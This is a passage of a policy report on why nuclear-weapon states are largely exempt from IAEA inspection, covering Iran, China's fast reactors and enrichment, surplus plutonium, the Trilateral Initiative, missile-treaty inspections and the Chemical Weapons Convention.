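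Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Grossi told the IAEA board that the previous quarter's only inspections in Iran had again been at Bushehr. The United States, Britain, France and Germany said that no technical obstacle kept inspectors from the damaged sites. Ten days later Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, ruled out inspections there as long as the IAEA refused to condemn the strikes, according to *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026), a report by the Iranian state outlet PressTV.

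Inspectors in Iran are therefore inspecting a power station that runs on low-enriched uranium but cannot check the uranium enriched to 60%. They have also never seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025. The IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it held any nuclear material when, according to Iran, it was attacked.

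## Is the near-exemption justified?

The near-exemption is easier to defend as a way to allocate a small inspection budget than as a permanent rule. It is hardest to defend for plants that separate plutonium or enrich uranium, because a government could use them to enlarge its arsenal and other governments would want to know if it did.

### The case for leaving them out

The argument has three premises:

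1. Safeguards exist to check that non-nuclear-weapon states keep their promise not to make nuclear weapons.
2. The five nuclear-weapon states made no such promise, and the treaty recognises that they have weapons.
3. The IAEA has limited money and few inspectors, so time spent in the five states is time it cannot spend where a breach is possible.

If all this is true, inspectors at civilian plants in the five states have no breach to find, so the IAEA should inspect those plants only when it gains something else from the visit, such as practice with a new type of plant.

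History supports the claim about what safeguards are for. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, recounts that before the treaty many states were considering nuclear weapons, or at least the ability to make them. Safeguards let them show that they had given up the idea. Some governments dispute that the five are allowed to keep their weapons. Iran told the treaty's 2026 Review Conference, a meeting normally held every five years, that American, British and French refusal to disarm was a "manifest violation". Counting plutonium at civilian plants would not prove that charge, even if it is correct.

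The claim about money is less convincing. Shea (2006) reports in *Financing IAEA Verification of the NPT* that inspections in the nuclear-weapon states are optional and that the IAEA cut them when its budget was frozen. These inspections took only about 5% of inspectors' field days in 2018, and in Iran, Syria and North Korea the agency has lacked access more than funds. Inspecting the five nuclear-weapon states would take inspectors away from other countries only if full inspection became compulsory without new money.

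Secrecy is a separate argument for the near-exemption. An inspector who spent weeks in a plant that once served a weapons programme might learn something useful to bomb-makers in their home country. Dougherty, Fainberg and colleagues (1996), in *Routine Inspection Effort Required for Verification of a Nuclear Material Production Cutoff*, a US study from Brookhaven National Laboratory, suggest that the United States and Russia might for this reason prefer to inspect each other. Secrecy is a good reason to restrict access to former military plants, but a weak one for restricting access to power reactors of a type sold abroad. Inspectors also already enter centrifuge halls in Germany and Japan under rules that protect the technology.

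### Competition and theft

The 1967 complaint that inspections would put non-nuclear-weapon states at a commercial disadvantage is much weaker now, because inspectors spend only a few days a year at a typical power reactor.

Enrichment companies have a better claim, because inspectors spend much longer at their plants. Their main uninspected competitor is Russia, which exported $2.7 billion of enriched uranium in 2023, according to Rust's article *Is Russia Helping China Expand Its Nuclear Weapons Program* for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. But Russia's low costs probably explain far more of those sales than the absence of inspectors does.

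Theft is a worry in any country with plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and terrorists would not care whether the material came from a nuclear-weapon state. But IAEA inspections are meant to catch governments, which are themselves responsible for guarding the material. In 1992 an engineer at a Russian institute in Podolsk stole about 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium over several months, taking so little at a time that the loss stayed within what the accounts allowed for waste. IAEA inspectors would probably have missed it too, because the total was far below a significant quantity. Outside inspection might push an operator to keep better records, but locks, guards and radiation detectors at the gate do more to prevent theft.

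### A starting point for disarmament

If the five nuclear-weapon states ever disarm, other governments will want to know that they have not hidden any plutonium. A policy brief from the Toda Peace Institute lists what checking this would require, including accurate estimates of how much material each state made for weapons and a history of every warhead. Critics of the exemption argue that nobody is compiling such a record.

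Inspecting civilian plants would resolve only a small part of the uncertainty about nuclear-weapon states' stocks, because the largest uncertainties concern military production that ended decades ago. Outside experts put China's stock of weapon-grade plutonium at 2.9 tonnes, give or take 0.6 tonnes, which is a margin of 75 significant quantities. Inspecting Chinese power stations would not narrow that margin. Early inspection would still help by ruling out civilian plants as a source of hidden material from the day inspectors arrived.

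John Carlson, who used to run Australia's safeguards office, sees the near-exemption as a matter of timing. In a paper summarised in NTI's *New Paper Reviews Expanded Safeguards*, he writes that the IAEA's priority has been to stop new states from getting the bomb, but that the nuclear-weapon states will have to accept safeguards or something equivalent as disarmament progresses. That order is reasonable if disarmament is progressing, but China's arsenal is growing, so waiting for disarmament could postpone inspection indefinitely.

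### China's fast reactors

The most serious objection is that civilian plants can supply arsenals. China has built two CFR-600 fast reactors at Xiapu, on its south-eastern coast. Operators can surround the core of such a reactor with a "blanket" of uranium, which absorbs stray neutrons and turns partly into plutonium. If they remove the blanket early, the plutonium is of the quality weapon designers prefer.

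China says the reactors are civilian but has not said how much plutonium their blankets will produce. In *China's Plutonium Production for Nuclear Weapons*, Albright, Burkhard and colleagues scaled figures from a French and a Japanese reactor of similar type and estimated 130 to 165 kg a year for each CFR-600. At that rate, the two reactors together would make 32 to 41 significant quantities a year and could double China's military plutonium stock in roughly a decade.

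The US Department of Defense expects China to need new plutonium for its growing arsenal and sees the reactors as a likely source. Rust doubts this and argues that there are simpler ways to make weapon plutonium. Russia and China also began cooperating on fast reactors in 1992, long before US intelligence found China's new missile silos. Albright and colleagues reply in effect that the reactors will produce plutonium cheaply anyway while generating electricity. Their argument is stronger now that China has paid for both reactors, but it shows only that China could use the plutonium and gives little indication of whether it will.

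China also stopped publishing its civilian plutonium stock. It had sent the IAEA a figure every year under guidelines that nine governments agreed to in 1997. The last figure, for the end of 2016, is in the IAEA's *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2017), where China describes reporting as its "commitment under the Guidelines". The stock was still small when China stopped reporting, having grown from 13.8 kg in 2010 to 40.9 kg, according to IPFM's *Countries*.

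The Japan Times (2023) quotes Pavel Podvig, a nuclear analyst at a United Nations research institute, who thought it "entirely possible" that the reactors were purely civilian but said the missing reports made him nervous. Rust sees a change in China's attitude to transparency but no direct sign of a weapons plan. Britain and the United States have also been late. Friess and colleagues noted that neither had sent its figures for 2023 by March 2025, though newer figures for both have since appeared. A delay of that length is a minor problem, but China's reports have been missing for years, and in that time it has built two reprocessing plants and two fast reactors.

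Without inspectors or declarations, outsiders have to rely on satellite images. China probably began trial operation of the second reactor in autumn 2026 without announcing it, according to *China likely started operation of its second CFR-600 breeder reactor* (Zhang 2026). Thermal images from October are consistent with this, but both reactors release their cooling water at the same place, so warm water alone cannot show which one is running.

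An IAEA inspector could settle that in an afternoon, count the blanket assemblies and follow them to a reprocessing plant. China's voluntary offer agreement would still let it withdraw the plutonium for weapons. But other governments would probably learn of the withdrawal sooner than they would from satellites, and China would have to decide whether the plutonium was worth their reaction.

Inspectors might even find a breach, though not of the NPT. Russia supplied the first reactor's fuel on condition that China use it peacefully, and Russian export rules extend that condition to by-products. Albright and colleagues note that the agreement covers only the first reactor and leaves enforcement to Russia, which now depends heavily on Chinese trade. An industry source told Zhang that the second reactor is also using Russian fuel, which would strengthen the case that the same condition applies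 there. The argument for the exemption does not account for promises like these, which bind nuclear-weapon states and could usefully be checked.

Monitoring only the reactors would leave another route open, because China can also make warheads with highly enriched uranium. Its enrichment capacity will reach about 15.4 million separative work units (a measure of enrichment effort) a year by the end of 2026, roughly double the 2020 level, according to Zhang (2026) in *China's Uranium Enrichment Expansion*. A kilogram of weapon-grade uranium takes about 200 units, so 1% of that capacity could produce more than 25 significant quantities a year. Zhang concludes that the expansion probably serves weapons as well as power stations, and names a plant at Emeishan as the most likely source of new weapon uranium. The IAEA does not inspect that plant, since the only enrichment plant it inspects in China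 is in a different province.

### Does unfairness make other states refuse inspection?

A rule that binds only some states may lose their support. After the 2026 Review Conference failed, the United Nations' disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said it was wrong for the five nuclear-weapon states to assume that others would go on keeping their promises if the five did not keep theirs. Any loss of support would probably be clearest in whether states accept the additional protocol, because they are free to refuse it.

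Brazil offers the clearest evidence. In its 2008 national defence strategy, it said it would accept no additions to the treaty's restrictions until the nuclear powers had made progress on disarmament, and it has declined the protocol. But Brazil also has centrifuge technology to protect and a nuclear submarine to build, and either would be reason enough to limit inspectors' access. Egypt has long linked its refusal to Israel, which is outside the treaty, so its complaint is mostly about a neighbour rather than the nuclear powers within the treaty.

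Some refusals may have less principled motives. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), the IAEA found that five countries, including Egypt and Syria, had failed to declare all their nuclear activities. Neither Egypt nor Syria has brought the protocol into force.

Most states have accepted the protocol despite the unequal treatment. The Carnegie Endowment counted 115 states with a protocol in force in 2012, and at least 136 non-nuclear-weapon states had one by the end of 2024. Brazil and Egypt belong to the New Agenda Coalition, which presses the five nuclear-weapon states to disarm, but so do Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, which have all accepted the protocol. Resentment of the five therefore does not predict very well whether a state will accept it.

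States have practical reasons to consent to inspection, which gives them access to foreign reactors and fuel and reassures their neighbours (*Strengthening Nuclear Safeguards*, Issues in Science and Technology). Those reasons depend on suppliers continuing to require inspection. In *Nuclear Safeguards Must Be Strengthened, Not Compromised* (August 2026), Carlson warned that a new American agreement to supply Saudi Arabia, which had long refused the protocol, would undermine efforts to strengthen safeguards. A supplier that drops its conditions may weaken inspection more than the exemption does.

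There is therefore little evidence that unfairness has changed any state's conduct. The one fairly good case is Brazil, which also had other motives. Unfairness has more clearly limited what the treaty's members can agree on. Many of them oppose making the protocol compulsory, and a government would understandably hesitate to accept another duty that the five nuclear-weapon states can tailor to suit themselves.

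### Who has asked for more

The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of some 120 mostly developing countries, wants the five nuclear-weapon states to accept the same full safeguards as everyone else. It repeated the demand at a preparatory meeting in 2023, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024).

India, which belongs to the movement but not to the treaty, has gone further and called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". But its own practice has moved closer to that of the five nuclear-weapon states. India decides which of its facilities count as civilian and opens those to the IAEA, and its additional protocol, like China's and Russia's, has no provision for extra visits. The treaty's members still ask India to join as a non-nuclear-weapon state and put all its facilities under safeguards. The United Nations recorded this request again at a preparatory meeting in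 2024.

The 2010 Review Conference, the last to agree on an outcome, called for wider safeguards at peaceful facilities in the nuclear-weapon states, but only under the existing voluntary offers, in the most economical and practical way, and as far as the IAEA's resources allowed. Safeguards on everything, in every state, would follow only after the complete elimination of nuclear weapons. The call had no visible effect on the number of facilities the IAEA selects.

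The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without agreement, mainly because the United States and Iran could not settle a paragraph about Iran's nuclear programme. During the talks, the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, according to Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The final version no longer mentioned halting the production of material for weapons or dismantling the plants that make it (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026).

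Early drafts would have required the five nuclear-weapon states to report on their own conduct and discuss the reports with other members in every five-year cycle. By the last day, the draft required this for only one cycle, with the discussion held in a "private plenary", which Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, takes to mean a session without outside organisations. The draft was not adopted, so even this reduced requirement never took effect.

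### A ban on producing weapon material

A treaty banning the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons would give inspectors in the five nuclear-weapon states a violation to look for. President Bill Clinton proposed one in September 1993, and the United Nations General Assembly endorsed negotiations. Non-nuclear-weapon states already accept all the checks such a treaty would need, so almost all the new inspections would take place in the five nuclear-weapon states and in India, Israel and Pakistan.

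Inspectors would have to visit every enrichment and reprocessing plant in those eight states, including closed ones, to confirm that each plant was shut, was making nothing forbidden, or was putting all its new material under safeguards. They would then have to track that material. For example, a state might keep 10 tonnes of old plutonium outside the treaty and separate another tonne for reactor fuel. If inspectors lost track of the new tonne, the state could put it into warheads and claim that it came from the old stock.

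The checks could be less exact than in Japan or Germany. Dougherty and colleagues argue that a treaty meant to cap large arsenals need not detect the loss of a single significant quantity, which would be impossible to measure at some older plants anyway. Secret plants would be harder to deal with, so the study considers "challenge" inspections, in which one state can demand to visit a suspicious site in another, perhaps with a limit of two a year for each state and a charge for accusations that prove groundless.

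Talks have never properly started. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva works by consensus, so any of its 65 members can block negotiations. For some years China and Russia wanted parallel talks on weapons in space, and in 2004 the United States declared that the ban could not be effectively verified. Pakistan has blocked the negotiations since 2009, objecting that a ban on new production alone would preserve India's lead in existing material.

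The other states also disagree about whether to include old stocks. Including them would turn a cap on arsenals into a step towards shrinking those arsenals, and would bring inspectors much closer to the weapons. A SIPRI study treats this as one of the basic choices in designing verification, along with which materials to count and which plants to inspect. In 2018, a United Nations expert group agreed on a report about possible terms. The Vienna Group of Ten (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and several European states) has called for negotiations to begin at once and for all states to stop production in the meantime. Britain, France, Russia and the United States have announced that they stopped long ago, but China has made no such pledge.

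### What full coverage would cost

Dougherty and colleagues made the most detailed public cost estimate, using a list of about 875 facilities in the eight states. For each facility, they counted the days that IAEA inspectors usually spend at that type of plant, then multiplied the total by $8,000, roughly what a day of inspection cost the agency in 1993.

| What inspectors would cover in the eight states | Person-days a year | Cost a year | Extra inspectors |
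|---|---|---|---|
| All civilian nuclear activities, as in non-nuclear-weapon states | 35,000 | $280 million | 850 |
| Enrichment and reprocessing plants, and the weapon-usable material they newly produce | 29,000 | $230 million | 710 |
| The same production and material, checked less intensively, with wider declarations | 10,000 | $80 million | 240 |

In 1993 the IAEA had about 200 inspectors, who spent 8,200 person-days on inspections, and a safeguards budget of $65 million. Full coverage would therefore have made the work more than five times as large. The IAEA's own study gave a lower estimate of 25,400 person-days and $140 million, partly because the IAEA knew of fewer facilities and partly because the study assumed a lower cost per day.

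A few plants account for most of the inspection work. A large reprocessing plant needs about 935 person-days of inspection a year, because inspectors have to be there whenever it is running, while an ordinary power reactor needs nine. The study assumed that 19 large reprocessing plants would be operating. Several have closed since, including both of Britain's. Without any of the 19, the first figure in the table falls to about 14,000 person-days.

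At those rates, inspecting every power reactor in the United States would take about 850 person-days a year and cost around $7 million in 1993 prices. This would answer most of the old commercial complaint for very little money, but it would show almost nothing about whether anyone was making material for weapons. Inspecting the plants that could make it costs far more, and the five nuclear-weapon states have been least willing to pay for broad coverage of those plants. In 1996 they wanted a production ban to exclude civilian power reactors and spent fuel, but this exclusion would have cut the inspectors' work by only about a fifth.

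Governments could afford even the most expensive version. Shea suggested a 1% levy on the cost of generating nuclear power, which he thought would raise $700 million a year in the United States alone. His estimate looks too high, but a fifth of it would have exceeded the $120 million that the IAEA was then spending on safeguards worldwide. He says budgets also stay small because member states do not want international organisations to acquire powers that might one day be used against them.

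## Have weapon states ever accepted inspection of their most dangerous holdings?

The United States and Russia have accepted inspections far more intrusive than anything in their voluntary offer agreements. Each has let the other's officers count the warheads on its missiles, and both let international inspectors watch them destroy their chemical weapons. They mostly agreed when a rival had to accept inspection too, or when they no longer wanted the weapons. Foreign inspectors have had little access to nuclear warheads themselves, and no treaty has allowed them to watch a state take one apart. Britain, France and China have never opened their nuclear forces to inspection.

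### Material left over from weapons

In September 1993 President Clinton announced that the United States would put nuclear material it no longer needed for defence under IAEA safeguards. According to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, the aim was to show that the United States was dismantling weapons openly and permanently, and meeting its obligations under the NPT. A few weeks before the treaty's members met in spring 1995 to decide whether to extend it indefinitely, Clinton said he had ordered 200 tonnes of plutonium and highly enriched uranium permanently withdrawn from the weapons stockpile.

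Only a small part of this came under inspection. According to Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative*, the United States submitted 10 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 2 tonnes of plutonium, and could have withdrawn all of it under its voluntary offer agreement.

Still, inspecting these sites was quite different from inspecting power stations. The uranium was at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, which had made uranium parts for bombs. About a tonne of the plutonium was at Hanford in Washington State, according to a Hanford Site planning document. More was at Rocky Flats in Colorado, where workers had shaped plutonium into warhead cores.

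When the Department of Energy decided to close Rocky Flats early, it converted an old weapons reactor at Savannah River, K-Area, into a plutonium store. *Cost Effective Measures for Meeting International Atomic Energy Agency Requirements in Storage* (Smith and Ferris, 2000) describes the plan. The building would hold about 3,000 drums, each containing about 4.4 kg of plutonium. Staff would weigh each arriving drum, measure its radiation to work out how much plutonium it held, and seal it. Cameras would then monitor the store. For safety reasons nobody could open a drum there, so inspectors could not take samples. If they wanted one opened, the United States would have to move it to another building, which might not be on its list of facilities eligible for inspection.

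The Savannah River National Laboratory (2020) reported that IAEA inspectors had been visiting K-Area for almost twenty years. K-Area is the only site from the Clinton offer still under inspection. The highly enriched uranium was no longer under safeguards by 2018, and the United States has blended much of its surplus uranium down into reactor fuel.

K-Area was built to take only "non-pit" plutonium. A pit is the plutonium core of a warhead, and its shape, weight and exact composition are secret. The United States could show inspectors drums of plain metal and oxide without revealing secrets, but most of its surplus was in other forms. Even at the end of 2024, 44.8 of the 49.4 tonnes of plutonium it had declared outside the weapons programme were in a category that IPFM believes is mostly weapon components. The IAEA can't use its ordinary methods on such components, because weighing and measuring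 them precisely would reveal what is secret about them.

### How to check a container without learning what is in it

The United States, Russia and the IAEA tried to solve this problem through the Trilateral Initiative. From 1996 to 2002 they worked on a system for inspecting secret forms of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, including complete warheads. Unlike the Clinton offer, it would not let a state withdraw material it had submitted. Russia could also submit material, so the United States would no longer be the only one of the two doing so.

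Secrecy had a legal purpose as well as a military one. Many IAEA inspectors come from non-nuclear-weapon states, and if one of them learned the weight of an American pit, the United States could be in breach of its promise not to help such countries make weapons.

The technical teams first looked for an instrument that could not pick up secret information at all. They found none, so they let the instruments measure freely and hid the readings behind an "information barrier". This is a sealed system that takes the detailed measurement, compares it with limits both sides have agreed in advance, and shows the inspector only "pass" or "fail". For plutonium it asked three questions:

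1. Is there plutonium in the container? Each isotope gives off gamma rays of particular energies, which a detector can recognise.
2. Is it weapon-grade? The same gamma rays show the mix of isotopes. The container passes if it has at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240.
3. Is there enough of it? Plutonium-240 atoms sometimes split by themselves and release several neutrons at once. Counting these bursts gives the mass of plutonium-240, and the isotope mix then gives the total.

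In an invented example, a container holds a component that is 94% plutonium-239 and 6% plutonium-240. The ratio is almost 16 to 1, so it passes the second test. The neutron counter measures 0.12 kg of plutonium-240. Since that is 6% of the total, the container must hold 2 kg of plutonium, and if the agreed minimum is 1.5 kg, it passes the third test as well. The inspector sees three passes and learns that the container holds at least 1.5 kg of weapon-grade plutonium, but not the exact mass, the percentage of plutonium-240 or the component's shape.

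This is enough to keep track of plutonium, but it does not prove that the object came from a warhead, because a plain lump of weapon-grade plutonium would also pass. The negotiators had considered confirming that an object was a particular model of warhead, or following warheads from the moment they came off a missile. They decided that either would risk exposing too many secrets.

Once a container had passed, inspectors would seal it and follow it to a plant that turned the component into ordinary plutonium. They would check every container that entered or left the plant and go inside once a year, to make sure that nobody was piling up components or using an undeclared exit, but they would not see the work itself. After the conversion, normal safeguards could take over.

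The monitoring was also meant to be much less accurate than ordinary safeguards. Shea reports that the working group never formally adopted a detection goal, but in practice planned to notice a removal of about 1% of the monitored stock. For a stock of 34 tonnes, that is 340 kg, or more than 40 significant quantities. In Japan, the IAEA is concerned about the loss of a single significant quantity, 8 kg. A looser goal is enough for states that already have large arsenals, as it is with a ban on producing weapon material.

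Trust in the measuring instrument remained a serious difficulty. The Americans and the IAEA would worry that a Russian-built instrument was rigged to show "pass", while the Russians would worry that one built by outsiders was secretly storing the readings. The joint working group reported in 2002 that no technical problem would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. But VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative on the IAEA Verification*, a Vienna research centre's summary of a later talk by Shea, lists trust in the instruments among the unresolved issues. Inspectors can reduce the problem by testing the machine on known samples, or by having several identical machines built and choosing one at random to take apart. Russian and American scientists demonstrated a prototype with an information barrier in 2009, so the idea works, at least in a laboratory.

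By November 2001 the two governments were close to agreeing on a model legal text. But the Bush administration did not support the disarmament programme that NPT members had adopted in 2000, which included support for the initiative, and President Putin's government was less interested than its predecessor. In September 2002 the two governments declared the work a success and ended it, leaving each state to make its own agreement with the IAEA, which neither has done. The instruments were imperfect, but the main reason inspectors did not get access to the pits was the loss of political interest.

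Hibbs (2024), in *IAEA Safeguards and Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, suggests that a separate body could handle the early stages of a similar effort today, and pass material to the IAEA only after a state had removed or masked anything that could reveal a design. That would protect the secrets better, but states without nuclear weapons would have to trust the separate body about where the plutonium came from.

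### The agreement to get rid of 34 tonnes each

Shea thinks the Trilateral Initiative also lost momentum because of a competing agreement. In 2000 the United States and Russia signed the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement, in which each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium. By the IAEA's measure, each country's 34 tonnes was enough for more than 4,000 bombs. A different team of American officials negotiated this agreement, and the IAEA first heard of it when the text was almost finished. The agreement allowed for IAEA inspection later, but had no provisions for how inspectors would deal with plutonium in secret forms.

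Both countries planned to turn the plutonium into reactor fuel. Using it in a reactor changes the mix of isotopes and leaves the remaining plutonium inside highly radioactive spent fuel, so it would be hard to put back into weapons. Russia continued with this approach, but the American fuel plant became too expensive, so the United States decided to dilute its plutonium with other material and bury it in New Mexico. The agreement required Russia's consent to such a change, but the United States went ahead without it. Russia complained that burial didn't change the mix of isotopes, so the United States could in principle dig the plutonium up and use it in weapons again.

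Russia suspended the agreement in October 2016, citing "unfriendly actions" by the United States, and on 27 October 2025 Putin signed a law withdrawing from it. IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) argues that the agreement was never in force, because Russia never officially published its 2011 ratification law.

Putin's 2016 decree also said Russia would not use the 34 tonnes of plutonium for weapons or any other military purpose. IPFM believes this promise still stands, because the 2025 law does not revoke it. Russia probably has no reason to break it while it has so much other weapon-grade plutonium. But Putin could cancel the decree with another one, and no outside inspector has ever checked the material.

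### What has happened to the American plutonium

The United States eventually sought more inspection of its surplus plutonium. In 2016 the energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, promised that the IAEA would monitor the dilution of another six tonnes, beyond the 34, as a commitment that the plutonium would not return to weapons (Department of Energy, *United States Commits to IAEA Monitoring for the Verifiable Disposition*). Eight years later the United States and the IAEA were still negotiating how inspectors would measure and track up to 40 tonnes (Allender, Maxted and Gardner, 2024, *Declarations, Verification, and Disposition Tracking*). By then the United States had declared at least 61.9 tonnes of plutonium surplus to its weapons programme. The roughly 3 tonnes under safeguards at K-Area were about 5% of that.

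In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to stop diluting plutonium, except where it had legal obligations to South Carolina, and to offer the material to companies as reactor fuel. That October the department offered 19.7 tonnes, of which about 7.1 tonnes was weapon-grade, according to IPFM's *US Department of Energy makes plutonium available to industry* (2025). Clarke (2026), in *U.S. Selects Companies for Controversial Plutonium Transfer*, describes the whole amount as weapon-grade, but IPFM's figure comes from the breakdown in the tender. Negotiations with five companies began in May 2026 and were continuing in June.

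The change of plan has removed most of the work that the IAEA was preparing to monitor. Its effect on the plutonium already under safeguards is less clear. Savannah River Site's *K Area Complex* describes the store as the only facility in the American nuclear weapons complex with IAEA safeguards. There is no sign that the United States has withdrawn the material. Some of it might stay in the store for years, some might go to one of the companies, and some might still be diluted because of the promises to South Carolina.

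If a company did receive the plutonium, the IAEA might or might not keep inspecting it. A privately run fuel plant should count as a civilian facility under the American offer, and its new design would fit the IAEA's old criteria for selection. But if the United States did not list the plant, or the IAEA did not select it, IAEA safeguards would end when the plutonium left Savannah River. In its announcement, the Department of Energy (2026) promises "legally binding safeguards" and independent oversight but doesn't mention the IAEA. In American nuclear regulation, "safeguards" can also mean an operator's own accounting and security, so the promise may not mean IAEA inspection.

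Three Democratic members of Congress warned in September 2025 that other countries might copy the use of plutonium fuel, and that the plan would give away plutonium that "could otherwise help to maintain the nuclear arsenal", according to *Pitting Nuclear Modernization Against Powering AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Yet Clinton had said thirty years earlier that plutonium from the surplus would never go into a weapon again. If even supporters of disarmament regard some surplus material as a reserve for the arsenal, a foreign government has good reason to want more than a promise.

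### Counting each other's missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union went much further in their missile treaties, under which each side inspected the other. The Soviet government had resisted foreign inspectors for decades and gave way only under Mikhail Gorbachev. American negotiators had proposed inspections of almost any suspicious site at short notice, but dropped the idea in 1987 when it looked as if the Soviets might accept. American intelligence agencies, armed forces and contractors did not want Soviet officers at their own sites.

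The two sides settled on lists of sites and yearly quotas for inspections. The table covers the three treaties under which they inspected each other's missile forces.

| Treaty | Inspections took place | Main limit on each side | Yearly quota for each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF | 1988–2001 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 20 short-notice inspections at first, falling to 10 |
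| START | 1995–2009 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers | 25 at listed or suspect sites, including 10 to count warheads |
| New START | 2011–2020 | 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers | 18 |

The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah, to check what left the factories. Votkinsk still made a permitted long-range missile with a stage that resembled part of a banned missile, so the Americans installed an X-ray machine to scan containers leaving the plant.

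Under New START, American and Russian inspectors could count the warheads on each other's missiles while learning almost nothing about how the warheads worked. Inspectors gave at least 32 hours' notice but named the base only after they had landed. At the base they received a list of the missiles and the number of warheads on each, and picked one missile to check. The host opened the missile's nose behind a screen and covered the objects inside, and the inspectors then counted them. If the host said that an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could hold a neutron detector near it to check.

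The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under New START. In 2019, Russian officers were more likely to see an American missile base than IAEA inspectors were to see an American nuclear plant, since the IAEA made only four inspections in the United States that year.

These inspections have a good record. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure under any of the three treaties. Some violations may have gone undetected, but a large one would have been difficult to hide because countries also monitored compliance with satellites and intelligence agencies. The limits of inspection became clearer after it ended. In 2014, 13 years after the last INF inspections, the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. American intelligence had found the missile. The United States left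 the treaty in 2019.

The missile treaties also did not require countries to give up any nuclear material, such as plutonium. The INF Treaty let each side remove and keep the warheads before destroying the missiles. New START limited warheads on deployed missiles but not those in storage.

Reciprocity made the inspections acceptable, but it also meant they could stop on both sides at once. The United States and Russia paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to restart them, saying that Western sanctions made travel harder for its inspectors than for American ones. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts what followed. The United States reported in January 2023 that Russia was violating the treaty, and the next month Russia suspended its participation, mainly citing Western support for Ukraine. In June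 the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. Both governments said they would keep to the treaty's limits on numbers, but neither could inspect the other's missiles up close. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, nearly six years after the last inspection.

### One rule for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, applies the same rules to all 193 members. They must declare any chemical weapons they have, destroy them and accept inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). They must also open parts of their chemical industry to inspection, because many ordinary chemicals can be used to make weapons.

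The members with the most weapons therefore received the most inspection. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and the United States almost 28,000, together more than nine tenths of the world's declared stock. Inspectors stayed at destruction plants while they were running to confirm that the agents being destroyed were those the state had declared. During the 2000s, about four fifths of the OPCW's inspection days went to weapons stores, former weapons factories and destruction plants, mostly in these two countries. The share of IAEA inspection days that goes to the five nuclear-weapon states is closer to a twentieth.

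The convention also requires states with chemical weapons to pay for inspectors to verify that the weapons are destroyed, unless the members decide otherwise. This largely avoids the dispute over costs that the IAEA faced in the 1970s.

It helped that neither country much wanted the weapons. Many were old and some leaked. In 1985, before the convention existed, the US Congress had ordered most of the American stock destroyed. Joining also had commercial advantages, since the convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it. American chemical companies supported ratification, even though it would bring inspectors into their plants.

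Both countries missed the original deadline of 2007 and the extended one of 2012. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017. The United States destroyed its last weapon, a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin, in Kentucky in July 2023. It was also the last of the 72,304 tonnes that members had declared. The large inspection effort in the two countries then ended, and inspectors now spend more of their time at ordinary chemical plants.

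OPCW inspectors normally go to declared sites. For hidden sites, the convention provides for challenge inspections, which any member can request at any site in another member state. The state cannot refuse, and the OPCW's council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The state can still limit what inspectors see, under managed-access rules much like those in the IAEA's additional protocol.

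In nearly thirty years, no state has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Britain did not request one even in 2018, when it accused Russia of using a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, only months after the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stock. A government may hesitate because an inspection that found nothing would seem to clear the accused, and because the accused could ask for one in return. The power to inspect might still deter some cheating, but there's no way to tell how much. Because it has never been used, it provides no evidence that a strong state would let inspectors into a secret weapons laboratory.

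American law gives some reason to doubt it. The convention sets the same rules for every member and does not allow reservations to its main articles, so Congress added its own restrictions in the 1998 law that implements it. The President may refuse an inspection that could threaten national security. This power is very close to the national-security exclusion in the American nuclear agreement, though no President has had to use it against a challenge inspection. The law also prohibits sending samples that inspectors take in the United States abroad for analysis, and it exempts some mixtures with low concentrations of controlled chemicals from declaration.

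### What made them agree

The cases differ in who else had to accept inspection, whether the state had to give anything up, how it could keep its secrets, and how it could leave the agreement.

| Case | Same inspection for rivals | Duty to reduce | Protection of secrets | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American surplus offer | No | None in the safeguards agreement | Inspectors saw only material in unclassified forms | Withdraw the material |
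| Trilateral Initiative | Planned for the United States and Russia | None, but material could not go back into weapons | Information barrier | None planned for material already submitted |
| Plutonium disposition agreement | Planned for both | 34 tonnes each | Never fully settled | Russia suspended it, then left |
| INF, START and New START | Yes | Yes | Covers, escorts and agreed lists of sites | Three or six months' notice |
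| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes, for all members | Destroy everything | Limits on access, with further limits in American law | 90 days' notice |

Protecting secrets was clearly necessary but not enough. The Trilateral Initiative had the most elaborate protection and led to no inspections, while New START inspectors worked at far more sensitive sites with little more than covers and a neutron detector. Baker also points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, information that governments normally guard closely.

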